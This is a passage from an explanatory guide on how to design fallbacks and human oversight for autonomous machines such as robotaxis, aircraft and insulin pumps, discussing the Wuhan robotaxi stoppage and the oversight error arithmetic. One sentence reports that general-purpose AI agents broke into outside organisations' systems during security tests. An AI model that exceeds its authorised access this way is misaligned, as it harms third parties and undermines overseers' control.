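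Most lists of equipment go machine by machine, which hides the shared items. The buyer should sort this one by supplier, then by software, then by data and outside signal. Any name that appears beside both a machine and its backup, or beside a large part of the fleet, needs attention. For a city with 500 robotaxis, part of the result might look like this (all entries are illustrative):

| Shared item | Cars stopped at once | What else depends on it | Possible protection |
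|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile network | 200 | The recovery crews' phones | A second network, radios for the crews |
| Driving software | 500 | Nothing | Half the fleet stays on the previous version |
| Street map | 500 | The recovery crews' directions | The last good copy, stored in each car |
| Depot's power supply | 150 | The gates and chargers | A gate that opens by hand |

The third column is easy to forget, but it can matter most. If the recovery crews use the same mobile network as the cars, a network failure that strands the cars also stops anyone from sending the crews. The buyer should also note whether the machines can be repaired remotely, because this greatly affected how long the CrowdStrike failure lasted.

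Next, the buyer should test the list of dependencies. Engineers can disconnect a few cars from the mobile network on a closed track, or give a test copy of the backup the exact input that stopped the main system. These tests often reveal a dependency that nobody had listed. The buyer should also check the list whenever a supplier changes something, because a supplier that moves to a different cloud company can create a shared fault even if the machine itself is unchanged.

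A list of shared items could have shown that both flight-plan systems ran the same software, and that anything able to stop one could stop the other, but no list would have included "two places called DVL". The buyer should therefore assume that each shared item will fail one day for an unforeseen reason, and compare the number of machines that would stop with the number the available crews could handle. If 500 cars would stop and the crews can clear 50 in the time the city can tolerate, the city needs a smaller fleet, more crews or cars that can get themselves off the road.

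## Deciding what the machine does when it or its network fails

A city that can't clear 500 stopped cars could instead require cars that don't stop in traffic when the network fails. A car can do this only if enough of its control runs on board, so the buyer has to decide how much will run there before choosing a fallback.

### What has to run on board

A controller that receives its measurements late corrects an error that has already changed, so it can push the machine further in the direction it is already swinging. The same thing happens when someone turns up the heat in an unfamiliar shower, feels no change, turns it up again, and gets scalding water.

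Engineers can calculate how much extra delay a loop will tolerate. When a machine swings back and forth around its setpoint, the loop typically responds strongly to slow swings and weakly to fast ones. At one speed of swing, called the crossover frequency, the response is exactly as large as the error. The phase margin is how much later the correction could arrive at that frequency, measured as an angle within the cycle, before it reinforced the swing instead of opposing it. The delay margin is then

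delay margin = phase margin / crossover frequency

with the phase margin in radians. For example, a loop with a phase margin of 45 degrees (0.785 radians) and a crossover frequency of 3 radians a second tolerates 0.785 / 3, or about 0.26 seconds.

With a delay of 0.26 seconds, the swings never die out, and with a longer one they grow. The machine behaves badly even at much shorter delays. A delay of 0.1 seconds already uses up 17 of the 45 degrees, so a careful designer would keep the delay far below 0.26 seconds. The delay includes the time to send the measurement to the server, calculate the command there and send it back, both when the network is unusually slow and when its speed is average.

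The same 45 degrees allows very different delays in different machines. A loop ten times as fast, such as one that keeps a small drone level, tolerates only 26 milliseconds, while a heating controller with a crossover frequency of one radian an hour tolerates 47 minutes. Both frequencies are illustrative. A distant server could therefore control the heater but shouldn't be used to keep the drone level.

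A stable loop can still be too slow. A delay of 250 milliseconds is just within the margin in the first example, but a car moving at 30 metres a second would travel 7.5 metres, more than its own length, before a command to brake arrived. Storing future commands in the car, as in the obstacle-avoidance tests described earlier, can cover a gap in the connection, but those commands would not account for a child who ran into the road after the server calculated them.

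Losing the connection is equivalent to an endless delay, so the machine needs to have on board every control loop that can't tolerate the worst delay, along with everything required to reach a safe state without the network. For a robotaxi, that means sensing, steering, braking and enough of the map to find somewhere to park. Bookings and advice can be handled remotely.

### Choosing the fallback

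Stopping is a popular fallback because it is easy to design and test. It suits some machines much better than others:

| Machine | Stop at once | Continue with reduced ability | Finish the task | Hand over to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heater | Prevents a fire, but the house cools | Hold one modest temperature | No natural end in winter | The occupant uses the buttons, if at home and able |
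| Car on a fast road | Leaves an obstacle in fast traffic | Slow down and make for the shoulder or next exit | Possible if only the connection has failed | Nobody is at the wheel of a robotaxi |
| Aircraft | Impossible in flight | Fly to a suitable airport with fewer automatic functions | Possible if enough equipment still works | The pilots take over, if there are any |
| Insulin pump | Glucose climbs over several hours | Deliver the programmed background rate | No natural end | The user tests their blood and injects |

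The choice also depends on which part has failed. A heater that loses its Wi-Fi should keep working as before. If its temperature sensor fails, it can't regulate the temperature, so it should stop or run for a fixed part of each hour, with the thermal cut-out as protection. An insulin pump that loses its glucose readings can return to the background rate, but a pump that detects it is delivering too much should stop and sound an alarm. The user then has some hours to find another source of insulin. A buyer should therefore ask for a list of faults, including faults that occur together, with a fallback for each.

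If a car on a fast road takes 30 seconds to reach the shoulder after a fault, at an average of 20 metres a second (illustrative figures), it travels 600 metres, and its sensors, steering and brakes have to work all the way. This usually requires some duplicate equipment, such as a second steering motor and a smaller backup computer. If the car can no longer detect the road at all, stopping in the lane with its hazard lights on may be the least bad choice.

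### Why an aircraft has to keep working

An aircraft in flight cannot pull over and stop as a car can, so its essential controls must be fail-operational, meaning that they keep working after a fault. They may have to do so for about a minute during an automatic landing, or for hours on an ocean crossing.

Suppose a fault occurs three hours from the nearest runway, and each control channel fails on average once in 10,000 hours (both figures are illustrative). If only one channel is left, it has a 3 in 10,000 chance of failing before the aircraft lands. If two are left and either can do the job, the chance that both fail is about one in 11 million, but it is considerably higher if the same fault can disable both.

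An aircraft can also give up some functions to keep others. When an Airbus airliner's flight computers lose reliable speed measurements, they drop some of the automatic limits that normally stop pilots from flying too slowly or pitching up too far. The control surfaces still respond to the pilots, who must then stay within those limits themselves.

A small drone that loses its radio link can often keep flying, because its onboard computer keeps it balanced. Its owner usually chooses in advance whether it should hover, land where it is or return home. If it is set to return home, it waits a few seconds in case the link comes back, climbs to a preset height, flies straight to its recorded take-off point and lands. This can go wrong if the preset height is lower than a crane on the way, or if the owner launched it from a boat that has since moved.

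Wind can also stop a drone from getting home. A drone 2 kilometres from home that flies at 10 metres a second needs 200 seconds to return in still air, but 1,000 seconds against a headwind of 8 metres a second. It should keep recalculating the charge it needs to get home, and turn back before the battery falls below that level. Jamming can block satellite navigation as well as the radio link, and the drone may then be unable to find its way home.

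Large drones that share the sky with airliners need a more predictable fallback. Their operators load a lost-link route beforehand and agree on it with air traffic control, and the drone's transponder can broadcast a code for a failed link. Controllers can then keep other aircraft away from the route even though nobody can command the drone.

### A simple program that can overrule a complicated one

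A car can have something like a heater's thermal cut-out: a small program, called a runtime monitor, that takes over when the room to stop is running out. Lui Sha and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed a well-known version, the Simplex design, in the 1990s. It combines a complex main controller with a simple backup controller that does little except reach a safe state. The monitor decides which of them is in charge:

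1. The main controller proposes a command, such as holding the present speed.
2. The monitor calculates where the machine would be at the next check if it followed that command.
3. The monitor then calculates whether the backup could still make the machine safe from there.
4. If it could, the command goes through. If not, the backup takes over at once.
5. The main controller gets control back only after a comfortable margin has returned, so that the two don't swap places several times a second.

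For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the backup simply brakes. The distance it needs is

d = v × t + v² / (2 × a)

where v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the rate of braking. At 15 metres a second, with 0.5 seconds of reaction and braking at 6 metres a second squared, the car covers 7.5 metres before the brakes bite and 18.75 metres while slowing down, or about 26 metres in all. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car travels another 1.5 metres between checks, so the backup has to start at about 28 metres.

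The rule must change when the obstacle is another moving car, because that car also moves forward while it brakes. If it is travelling at the same speed and can brake at 8 metres per second squared, it will cover about 14 metres before stopping, so a gap of about 12 metres is enough.

Even if an engineer proves that this small monitoring program follows its rule, the car can still crash if the program overestimates how hard the car can brake. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, the same rule would brake too late, and the car would hit the obstacle at 10.6 metres per second (38 km/h). The monitor has to assume the worst grip within the car's operating conditions, and something has to detect when the car has left those conditions.

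Detecting that is difficult because the conditions interact. A speed that is fine on a dry road and an amount of rain that is fine at low speed may be dangerous together, so a separate limit for each isn't enough. Christensen and colleagues propose a method that learns the permitted combinations from recorded data. Each recorded situation gives a score between 0 and 1 to the present one, depending on how similar they are, and the scores combine as

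1 − (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × …

If two recorded situations give scores of 0.6 and 0.5, for example, the combined score is 0.8. The machine counts as within its operating conditions if the combined score reaches a threshold, which the engineers set using data they held back. The method has been tried on artificial examples and an aviation case. It can react only to what the machine measures, so it wouldn't detect a slippery road if nothing on the car measured grip.

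The braking monitor also depends on correct sensing. If the main controller's software misses a pedestrian and the monitor uses the same list of objects, the monitor will calculate as if the road were empty. A separate radar that detects anything solid ahead, without identifying it, would be less likely to miss the pedestrian. Even that radar wouldn't have helped the woman beneath the Cruise robotaxi, because the braking rule covers only what is in front of the car.

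Sometimes no safe action is left. If someone steps out 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 15 metres a second, the car will still hit them at nearly 12 metres a second even if it brakes by this rule. The monitor can make the collision less severe, but the main controller could have prevented it only by driving more slowly near people who might step out.

Making the monitor more cautious has a drawback too. If it raised a false alarm once in ten million checks, at ten checks a second, each car would brake hard for no reason about every 278 hours. A fleet of 500 cars that each drive ten hours a day would brake this way about 18 times a day, with other drivers close behind.

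### The Wuhan stoppage

Stopping is the simplest fallback, and on the evening of 31 March 2026 many of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis in Wuhan, China, stopped at about the same time. *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* (Zhang, 2026) reports that calls to the traffic police began at about 8:57 pm. Videos showed cars standing on main roads and elevated highways with their hazard lights flashing while other drivers steered around them.

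The number of cars that stopped is approximate. The Los Angeles Times article *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* attributes "more than 100" to a preliminary police investigation, while a Reuters report in The Standard attributes "at least 100" to a traffic officer speaking in a video. The Chinese news portal iFeng later reported 80 to 100. Baidu had about 400 cars in Wuhan, according to Sing Tao Headline, so roughly a quarter of the fleet may have stopped.

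In an account relayed by FintecDaily, a passenger's car stopped just after turning a corner. The screen showed a fault message and instructions to stay inside with the seat belt on because staff would arrive in five minutes. After ten minutes nobody had come, and the passenger pressed the SOS button. Someone answered within seconds, blamed the network and offered a refund. The door opened normally, and the passenger walked away.

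Passengers on the elevated roads fared much worse. HK01, a Hong Kong news site, reports that a Mr Lu's car stopped in the middle of one, with trucks speeding past on both sides. He couldn't get through using the SOS button, and his calls on the car's phone line kept getting cut off. At around 10 pm, after what he described as nearly two hours, the car drove itself to the shoulder. He still didn't dare get out, and left only when police and an Apollo Go driver arrived at around 11. His account puts the stop at about 8 pm, almost an hour before the first police calls, so one of these times is probably wrong.

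A passenger named Ms Zhou told the same site that her car kept warning of a fault and telling her not to open the door, then drove on for more than ten minutes before stopping on an elevated road. A passing traffic officer helped her get off the road, and Apollo Go charged her the full fare. iFeng reported that another passenger called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered.

Police said early the next morning that everyone had got out safely, nobody was hurt and the cause appeared to be a "system failure", which they were still investigating. Later articles mention rear-end collisions with the stationary cars, but the police statement doesn't. Such collisions are plausible. By the braking rule, a driver approaching at 20 metres a second (72 km/h) who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs about 63 metres to stop, and may not see a stationary car from that far away on a curve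 at night.

### How well the cause is established

The most specific explanation came in July, when iFeng stated in an article that the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers and that this had triggered their "minimal-risk strategy", an automatic stop. The article gives no source, but its account fits what customer service told passengers about the network and would explain why so many cars stopped together. An unnamed industry insider had earlier guessed that a safety self-check was responsible.

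Lost contact with the servers is the most likely explanation, but it remains unconfirmed. A faulty update, an expired security certificate or a mistaken command from the server could also have stopped many cars at once, and would have looked the same to passengers. The failed SOS calls don't prove that contact was lost, because passengers from a hundred cars could have overwhelmed a call centre that was working normally. Wuhan's transport bureau promised in April to publish its findings, but in early September FintecDaily reported that Baidu still hadn't disclosed the cause or what it had changed.

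If it is right, the choice of fallback did more harm than the lost connection. Mr Lu's car later reached the shoulder by itself and Ms Zhou's drove for ten minutes after its first warning, which suggests that at least some of the cars could still steer and detect their surroundings. This is weak evidence, since contact may have returned before Mr Lu's car moved. ETNews, a South Korean newspaper, cites an argument by the Chinese technology site 36Kr that stopping can be right for one car but still endanger a city when dozens of cars do it together.

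A car that loses contact could instead refuse new passengers, leave the fast road and park on its own. It might get stuck on the way if it met a situation in which it would normally ask for advice. If, for illustration, each car needed advice once an hour on average and took ten minutes to park, about 15 of 100 cars would get stuck, at different times and places, instead of all 100 at once.

Baidu suspended the service throughout Wuhan on 1 April. Sing Tao Headline, citing Bloomberg, reported that officials from three national bodies had told cities to check their robotaxi programmes, and that China had stopped issuing new licences for self-driving cars. China was authorising robotaxis again by late July, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (San Vicente, 2026). In August Apollo Go returned to three Wuhan districts, mostly on quieter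 roads away from the centre.

### What China's new standard requires

China issued its first mandatory safety standard for level 3 and level 4 cars, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Legal Daily, reproducing the industry ministry's announcement, reports that work on the standard began in 2025, so it wasn't simply a response to Wuhan. The standard requires an automatic driving system to be at least as safe as a competent, attentive driver, and specifies when and how the system must carry out a minimal-risk manoeuvre.

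The clearest rules on lost communication are in the draft the ministry published in June. According to iFeng, if communication becomes unstable or remote assistance fails, the car has to choose and carry out a reasonable response using its own equipment. *从“证明能开”到“证明安全”！首部L3/L4级自动驾驶强制性国标报批* (刘, 2026) adds that a level 4 system must not rely on remote assistance to drive, and must keep doing all the driving itself while receiving help. A level 3 system has to perform a minimal-risk manoeuvre if the driver doesn't take over.

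TechNode reports that the final text is now public and covers remote assistance. The published summaries don't repeat those clauses, so a buyer should check that the final text still includes them. Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* reports that the drafters included a Baidu company, which is normal for a technical standard but is another reason to read the exact wording.

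The draft wording might not have prevented the Wuhan stoppage. If the cars stopped because they had lost their connection, they responded using their own equipment, and Baidu could argue that stopping was reasonable. It would be harder to argue that the cars matched a competent driver, because no competent driver would stop in the middle lane of a ring road when their phone lost its signal.

The ministry will enforce the standard when it approves each type of vehicle, according to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*. Type approval can establish how one car behaves, but a city also has to plan for many cars getting stuck at once. Shanghai has started to do this for its test and demonstration fleets. Its rules, in force from 30 October 2026, require operators to send staff to a stuck driverless car within 15 minutes, according to *Chinese Automated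 Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide compiled with the help of language models. If each crew can deal with only one car in that time, an operator with 100 cars stuck at once needs 100 crews.

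## Deciding what people should be responsible for

People have to do some jobs because the machine can't, such as moving a stuck robotaxi. Companies and regulators also give people jobs that overlap with the machine's work, such as checking a diagnosis or watching a car drive. Whether this overlap makes a system safer depends on how many of the machine's errors the person can correct in time, and on how often they interfere when the machine is right.

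### Four roles

People have the most direct control when they approve each action. The system proposes an action, such as renewing a prescription, and nothing happens until a person agrees. Utah's chatbot began this way, with doctors checking every renewal. A system run this way can work only as fast as people approve its actions.

Instead of approving each action, a person can watch the machine and stop it if something looks wrong, as a Tesla driver does with "Full Self-Driving". If the driver stops paying attention, the car keeps going, whereas a machine that needs approval would wait.

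One remote assistant can serve many robotaxis because each car's software requests help when it needs it, but the software won't request help with an error it hasn't detected. The Cruise robotaxi misclassified its collision, so it didn't request help before pulling over.

People can also set limits in advance and review the results afterwards. For example, a city might keep robotaxis off fast roads and examine every crash that causes an injury. These measures can't stop a mistake as it happens, but they may prevent later ones.

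Most systems combine these roles. In Gaube and colleagues' example of automated insulin delivery, the patient can override or suspend the automatic dosing at any time. A clinician reviews the records every three months and adjusts the settings, and the manufacturer sends out corrected software. The phrase "human in the loop" could describe any of these people, so a buyer should ask what each of them can do.

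### Choosing a role

Some roles require faster reactions than people have. At 15 metres a second, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs about 41 metres to stop, while the braking monitor described earlier needs about 28. If a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead, the monitor can prevent a collision that even an attentive driver can't. An air traffic controller has much more time. Some software predicts traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, so the controller can accept, change or reject its advice.

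It also matters whether someone can undo the action. A resident can correct a wrong heating setting in the morning, so reviewing it afterwards is usually enough. Nobody can take back a dose of insulin, so a review afterwards may come too late to prevent harm. Designers can sometimes make an action reversible by delaying it. If a pharmacy held each automatic prescription renewal for a day, a doctor could still cancel a bad one.

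A supervisor who sees only the machine's output can do little except agree with it or guess. A patient with an insulin pump can also notice shakiness and sweating, which can be signs of low glucose even when the sensor reads normal. A remote assistant for a self-driving car may recognise a police officer's gesture that the software can't interpret, but can't see past a truck that blocks the car's cameras.

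The person's errors also need to differ from the machine's. A doctor who diagnoses 90% of patients correctly when working alone might be right about only 20% of the patients the software misdiagnoses, because many of those cases are hard for anyone. The doctor could then correct at most a fifth of the software's errors. The separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed on the same inputs for a similar reason.

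The table applies these tests to six decisions. The roles in the last column are judgements, and a different product might need different roles.

| Decision | Time available | Can someone undo it? | What the person may know | Suitable role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake for a pedestrian | Under two seconds | No | Nothing that helps in time | Set limits and review results |
| Find a way round roadworks | Minutes, if the car has stopped safely | Usually | What the cones and workers' signals mean | Answer when asked |
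| Renew an anticoagulant | Hours or days | Until the patient takes it | New illnesses and other drugs | Approve each action |
| Reroute an aircraft long before a conflict | Several minutes | Usually | The pilot's situation, local weather | Approve each action |
| Try new driving software slowly on a closed track | Several seconds | Yes, unless the car hits something | What the test should look like | Watch with power to stop |
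| Adjust insulin overnight | Minutes to hours | No | Symptoms, but only when awake | Set limits and review results |

### When a second opinion adds errors

A supervisor who corrects some of the machine's errors will also overrule some correct decisions. Let p be the share of the machine's decisions that are wrong, c the share of those errors that the supervisor corrects, and q the share of correct decisions that the supervisor wrongly overrides. The total error rate is then

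p(1 − c) + (1 − p)q

The first part is the errors that get past the supervisor, and the second is the errors that the supervisor adds. Without a supervisor the error rate is p, so oversight reduces errors only if

q < pc / (1 − p)

If a machine is wrong in 1% of 10,000 decisions, it makes 100 errors. A supervisor who catches half of them corrects 50, but if the supervisor also overrides 1% of the 9,900 correct decisions, that adds 99 errors and the total rises to 149. Oversight reduces the total number of errors only if the supervisor overrides fewer than about 0.5% of correct decisions. If the machine is wrong just 0.1% of the time, that limit falls to about 0.05%, or one in every 2,000 correct decisions.

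| Machine's error rate | Highest useful q if the supervisor catches 50% | Highest useful q if the supervisor catches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6% | 10% |
| 1% | 0.51% | 0.91% |
| 0.1% | 0.050% | 0.090% |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 0.009% |

A sharper supervisor therefore helps less than one might expect, since going from 50% to 90% less than doubles the limit on q. Improving the machine tightens that limit by much more, so a supervisor who was useful last year can become harmful after a good update, even if their own performance hasn't changed.

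More simply, the condition is that more than half of the supervisor's overrides must be right. A hospital can check this without knowing p, c or q by following up the patients for whom a doctor overruled the software.

This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. If missing a brain bleed does 20 times as much harm as an unnecessary second scan, a supervisor who adds scans can be worthwhile even if q is as high as about 10%. The limit on q is lower when a wrong override does more harm than a missed error, as when a remote assistant tells a correctly stopped car to go. Buyers also have to measure c and q with real supervisors, because people who come to trust a machine tend to miss more of its errors (automation bias).

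Which cases a supervisor reviews can matter more than who the supervisor is. Suppose the software marks 500 of its 10,000 decisions as uncertain, and these contain 60 of its 100 errors. The supervisor catches half of the errors they see and wrongly overrides 3% of the correct decisions. If they review everything, the total rises from 100 errors to 347. If they review only the uncertain cases, they correct 30 errors and add about 13, so the total falls to 83. This is a strong argument for having people review only the cases the software marks as uncertain. However, the other 40 errors are in cases it did not mark, which nobody checks until someone reviews the results.

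### The case for human authority

People can sometimes handle situations that the designers never considered. One 737 MAX crew landed safely despite the MCAS fault, but two other crews crashed, which shows how unreliable this ability is.

Machines can also do things nobody authorised. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their general-purpose AI agents, programs that carry out long computer tasks by themselves, had broken into outside organisations' systems during security tests. The incidents are a good reason for people to keep the power to set limits and cut off access, even though those agents weren't controlling cars or aircraft.

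Supporters of human authority also want someone to be accountable. An accident inquiry can question a person, and a licensing board can take away a doctor's licence. But accountability doesn't require anyone to approve each action. An executive who decides where a fleet may operate can answer for that decision, and usually has more time to think about it than a supervisor has for each action.

A related argument concerns contestability, the ability of people affected by a decision to challenge it before someone who can change it. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, notes that people subject to automated government decisions often receive no notice and have no meaningful way to dispute them. He adds that rigid rules fit badly with the principle that officials should respond to individual circumstances. A patient whose renewal the chatbot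 refuses has a similar complaint. The argument is weaker for split-second control, because a pedestrian can't appeal against a braking decision. Even the patient may need only a doctor who can reverse the refusal afterwards.

I think the strongest argument for human oversight is that people protect against shared faults. They don't run the machines' software, so a bug that disables a whole fleet doesn't disable its supervisors. For example, a person could have dealt with the flight plan that stopped both British flight-plan computers. But people share weaknesses too. Pilots with the same training may misread the same warning, and if 100 cars need help at once, the assistants who normally keep them moving may not be able to respond to them all.

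### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

Fighter aircraft offer a clear case against always giving a person the final say. According to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), 75% of F-16 pilot deaths occur in crashes in which the pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System takes control from the pilot to prevent these crashes.

The software continually predicts the aircraft's path from its satellite position and altitude, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. If a crash is imminent, it prompts the pilot. If the pilot doesn't respond, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls into a climb at five times the force of gravity and then hands back control. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* explains that the recovery begins at the last instant and that the pilot can override it.

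In *Point of Recovery*, Shapiro describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in a hard turn and fell from an altitude of more than three miles to below 4,400 feet within seconds. His instructor, flying nearby, repeatedly called on him to recover. The instructor could see the problem and knew the remedy, but he couldn't control the student's aircraft. The automatic control system on the student's aircraft rolled it upright and began to climb, and the student survived.

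Here the machine supervises the pilot, but the same arithmetic applies. Because pilots fly close to the ground on purpose and are nearly always right to do so, even rare false takeovers could outweigh the system's benefit. The designers therefore put doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions, the system's purpose, third. Waiting until the last instant also reduces false takeovers, because a conscious pilot who meant to pull up would normally have done so by then.

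In testing that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. By the rule of three, this implies with 95% confidence that fewer than about one in 560 such recoveries would fail. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) later counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved, and JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* gives the manufacturer's newer figures of 12 aircraft and at least 13 pilots. These counts leave out false takeovers and crashes that the system failed to prevent. Still, a pilot who is unconscious seconds from the ground has almost no chance without the system, so there is little doubt that it saves lives. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy is set to install it on two of its aircraft types.

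Deferring to pilots for longer probably led to avoidable deaths. Shapiro reports that the technology worked by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme because of accident data it later found unusable. In 2003 Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the records and added the missing flying hours. He found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too slowly or were incapacitated, not because of combat or mechanical failure.

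A defender of human authority can reply that people chose the system's rules, that it flies the aircraft only briefly, and that a conscious pilot can overrule it. This is fair, but a defender who argues this way accepts that a person's authority can consist of setting limits beforehand. The record of MCAS, which also took over a control from pilots, shows how much the details of such a system's design matter.

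### Skills that fade without practice

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation takes away the everyday work that keeps operators able to handle emergencies. Designers automate the easy parts of a job and leave the operator with the parts they couldn't automate, which are often the hardest. The operator then has to do these parts only rarely and with little recent practice.

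*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of an organisation that uses software to check for errors and decides how much to spend on keeping its staff in practice. With the weakest software in the paper's example, software and staff together find 86.8% of errors, and the staff still find 75.0% when the software first fails. With the best software, they find 99.3% together, but the organisation has little reason to pay for practice, so its staff find only 21.5% when the software first fails.

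On these figures, the better software still finds more errors overall unless it is out of action nearly a fifth of the time. A buyer could reasonably choose it, but shouldn't then name the staff as the fallback. The figures illustrate a mechanism and don't come from a real organisation.

The best observational evidence comes from a study of colonoscopy. After several centres introduced software that helps doctors find growths called adenomas, doctors working without it found adenomas in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before. A change in the patients or in the doctors' effort could explain some of the fall, but Bainbridge's argument would predict such a fall.

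Supporters of human oversight can point to rules meant to preserve skills, but these help only if they cover the right skills. An American reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to stay active, and anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. An airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. However, pilots who rely on automation retain their hand-flying skills better than the thinking skills that go with them, and three routine landings don't give them practice in handling a rare failure.

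Retraining after the software fails is a poor substitute. Under Gan and Gan's formula, if skill fades by 10% a month and training takes four months to have an effect (months are an illustrative unit), an organisation must start with about 37% more skill than the minimum. A less demanding emergency measure is to let staff raise more false alarms. In their example, allowing the false-alarm rate to rise from 5% to 20% raises worst-case detection from 21.5% to 50.6%. In the terms used above, this raises c by accepting a larger q, which makes sense if missed errors are much more harmful than false alarms.

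### When required oversight protects a bad system

Green surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He found that most research contradicts the policies' assumption that people can oversee algorithms reliably. His more serious objection is that requiring oversight makes faulty systems look acceptable. Officials expect a person to catch the mistakes, so they approve systems they would otherwise have rejected.

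Suppose a regulator accepts an error rate of 1%, and a company offers software that is wrong 4% of the time. The company promises a supervisor who will catch 80% of the errors, which would bring the rate down to 0.8%. If the supervisor really catches 30%, the rate is 2.8%, even without counting wrong overrides. The supervisor has reduced the errors, yet the public is worse off than if the regulator had refused the software and kept a process that met the limit. (All these figures are illustrative.)

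Green proposes that an agency first justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, with evidence that any human oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency couldn't use the algorithm without approval. He doesn't want algorithms to decide alone. His examples come mainly from courts, policing and welfare, where people often disagree about the right decision. It is usually easier to establish whether a car stopped in time or an aircraft landed safely, so regulators of those machines have even less excuse for accepting a human supervisor without testing whether that person can supervise effectively.

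The usual reply, that an imperfect supervisor is better than none, doesn't answer Green's point about approval, because a regulator who is still deciding can also refuse the system or ask for a better one. The reply can be true of a system already in use, provided that the supervisor's overrides do more good than harm.

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the operator nearest to an accident to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In this analogy, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the company or designer, even if the operator had little control over what happened. In one case, a Waymo car passed a school bus after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information. The company had designed the question, chosen what the assistant could see and let the car act on the answer, but it would have been easy to blame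 the assistant.

Someone who values accountability can accept this criticism. Operators do make careless mistakes, and it can be right to hold them responsible. But a contract that makes a supervisor responsible for an error should also establish that they had the information, time and authority to correct it. Whoever designed or approved the arrangement should be responsible for everything else.

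### A framework for effective oversight

Gaube and colleagues judge human oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and set out five conditions for it to work. The supervisor must receive the right information in time, notice it, interpret it correctly, and have the authority, skill and willingness to act on it. An action that would help must also be available.

These conditions show why "the pilots will handle it" was a poor safety argument for the 737 MAX. The Lion Air crew had trouble interpreting the problem because nobody had told them about MCAS. The Ethiopian crew knew about it, but the remedy they had been given didn't work at that speed. Better training might have helped the Lion Air crew, but the Ethiopian crew needed a different design.

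The framework also distinguishes between supervising individual decisions, watching for patterns across many decisions, and enforcing the rules. A radiologist can correct one wrong report but may not notice that the software has become less accurate since the hospital changed scanners. Someone who tracks results over several weeks is more likely to notice, and someone else needs the power to suspend the software. All three must be able to contact one another, or the radiologist will go on correcting the same error.

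Gaube and colleagues applied a template based on the framework to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and diagnosis. Filling it in for hiring revealed that two people were officially responsible for oversight, so each might leave a problem to the other. This shows that the template can expose gaps on paper, but the researchers didn't measure whether closing them reduces harm. They also accept that a person may be unable to supervise some systems in real time, especially those in which several AI programs interact. People would have to build limits into such systems before putting them to work.

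## Testing whether the supervisors can do the job

An organisation that gives a supervisor information, authority and a stop button may still not know how many errors that person will catch. The two rates in the oversight arithmetic, c for errors corrected and q for correct decisions wrongly overridden, have to be measured because they depend on how alert and practised people are, how much warning they get and how much they trust the machine.

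### Watching for something that rarely happens

During the Second World War, British airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for German submarines. They were well trained and motivated, but they missed more signals as a watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. He had people watch a pointer that moved around a dial in single steps and report the occasional double step. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter on this research, their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. In later experiments, at least half of the total loss usually occurred in the first 15 minutes.

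After a long spell in which almost nothing happens, watchers can often still perceive the signal but want stronger evidence before they report it. They then make fewer correct detections as well as fewer false alarms, so both c and q go down. A company that counts only its supervisors' wrong interventions could mistake this for an improvement.

People also detect a larger share of signals when signals are common. If a machine improves from one error an hour to one a month, its supervisor will probably catch a smaller share of the remaining errors. But people who train with frequent signals keep some of the benefit after signals become rare, and Mackworth found that shorter watches, breaks and feedback helped. How much performance declines over time varies a lot between tasks. In some experiments with many displays, it hardly declined over several hours, though people missed plenty of signals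 throughout.

Unlike Mackworth's volunteers, who kept watching the dial, the operator of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, stopped watching the road on the night of 18 March 2018. The car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US accident investigators' report, the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed the software not to use emergency braking when it could only make a crash less severe, and had switched off Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking, relying on the operator instead.

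The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes, on its second lap of a set route. The operator was looking down towards her phone. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. Fortune (2019) reports that she was watching a video, and that less than five months earlier Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one.

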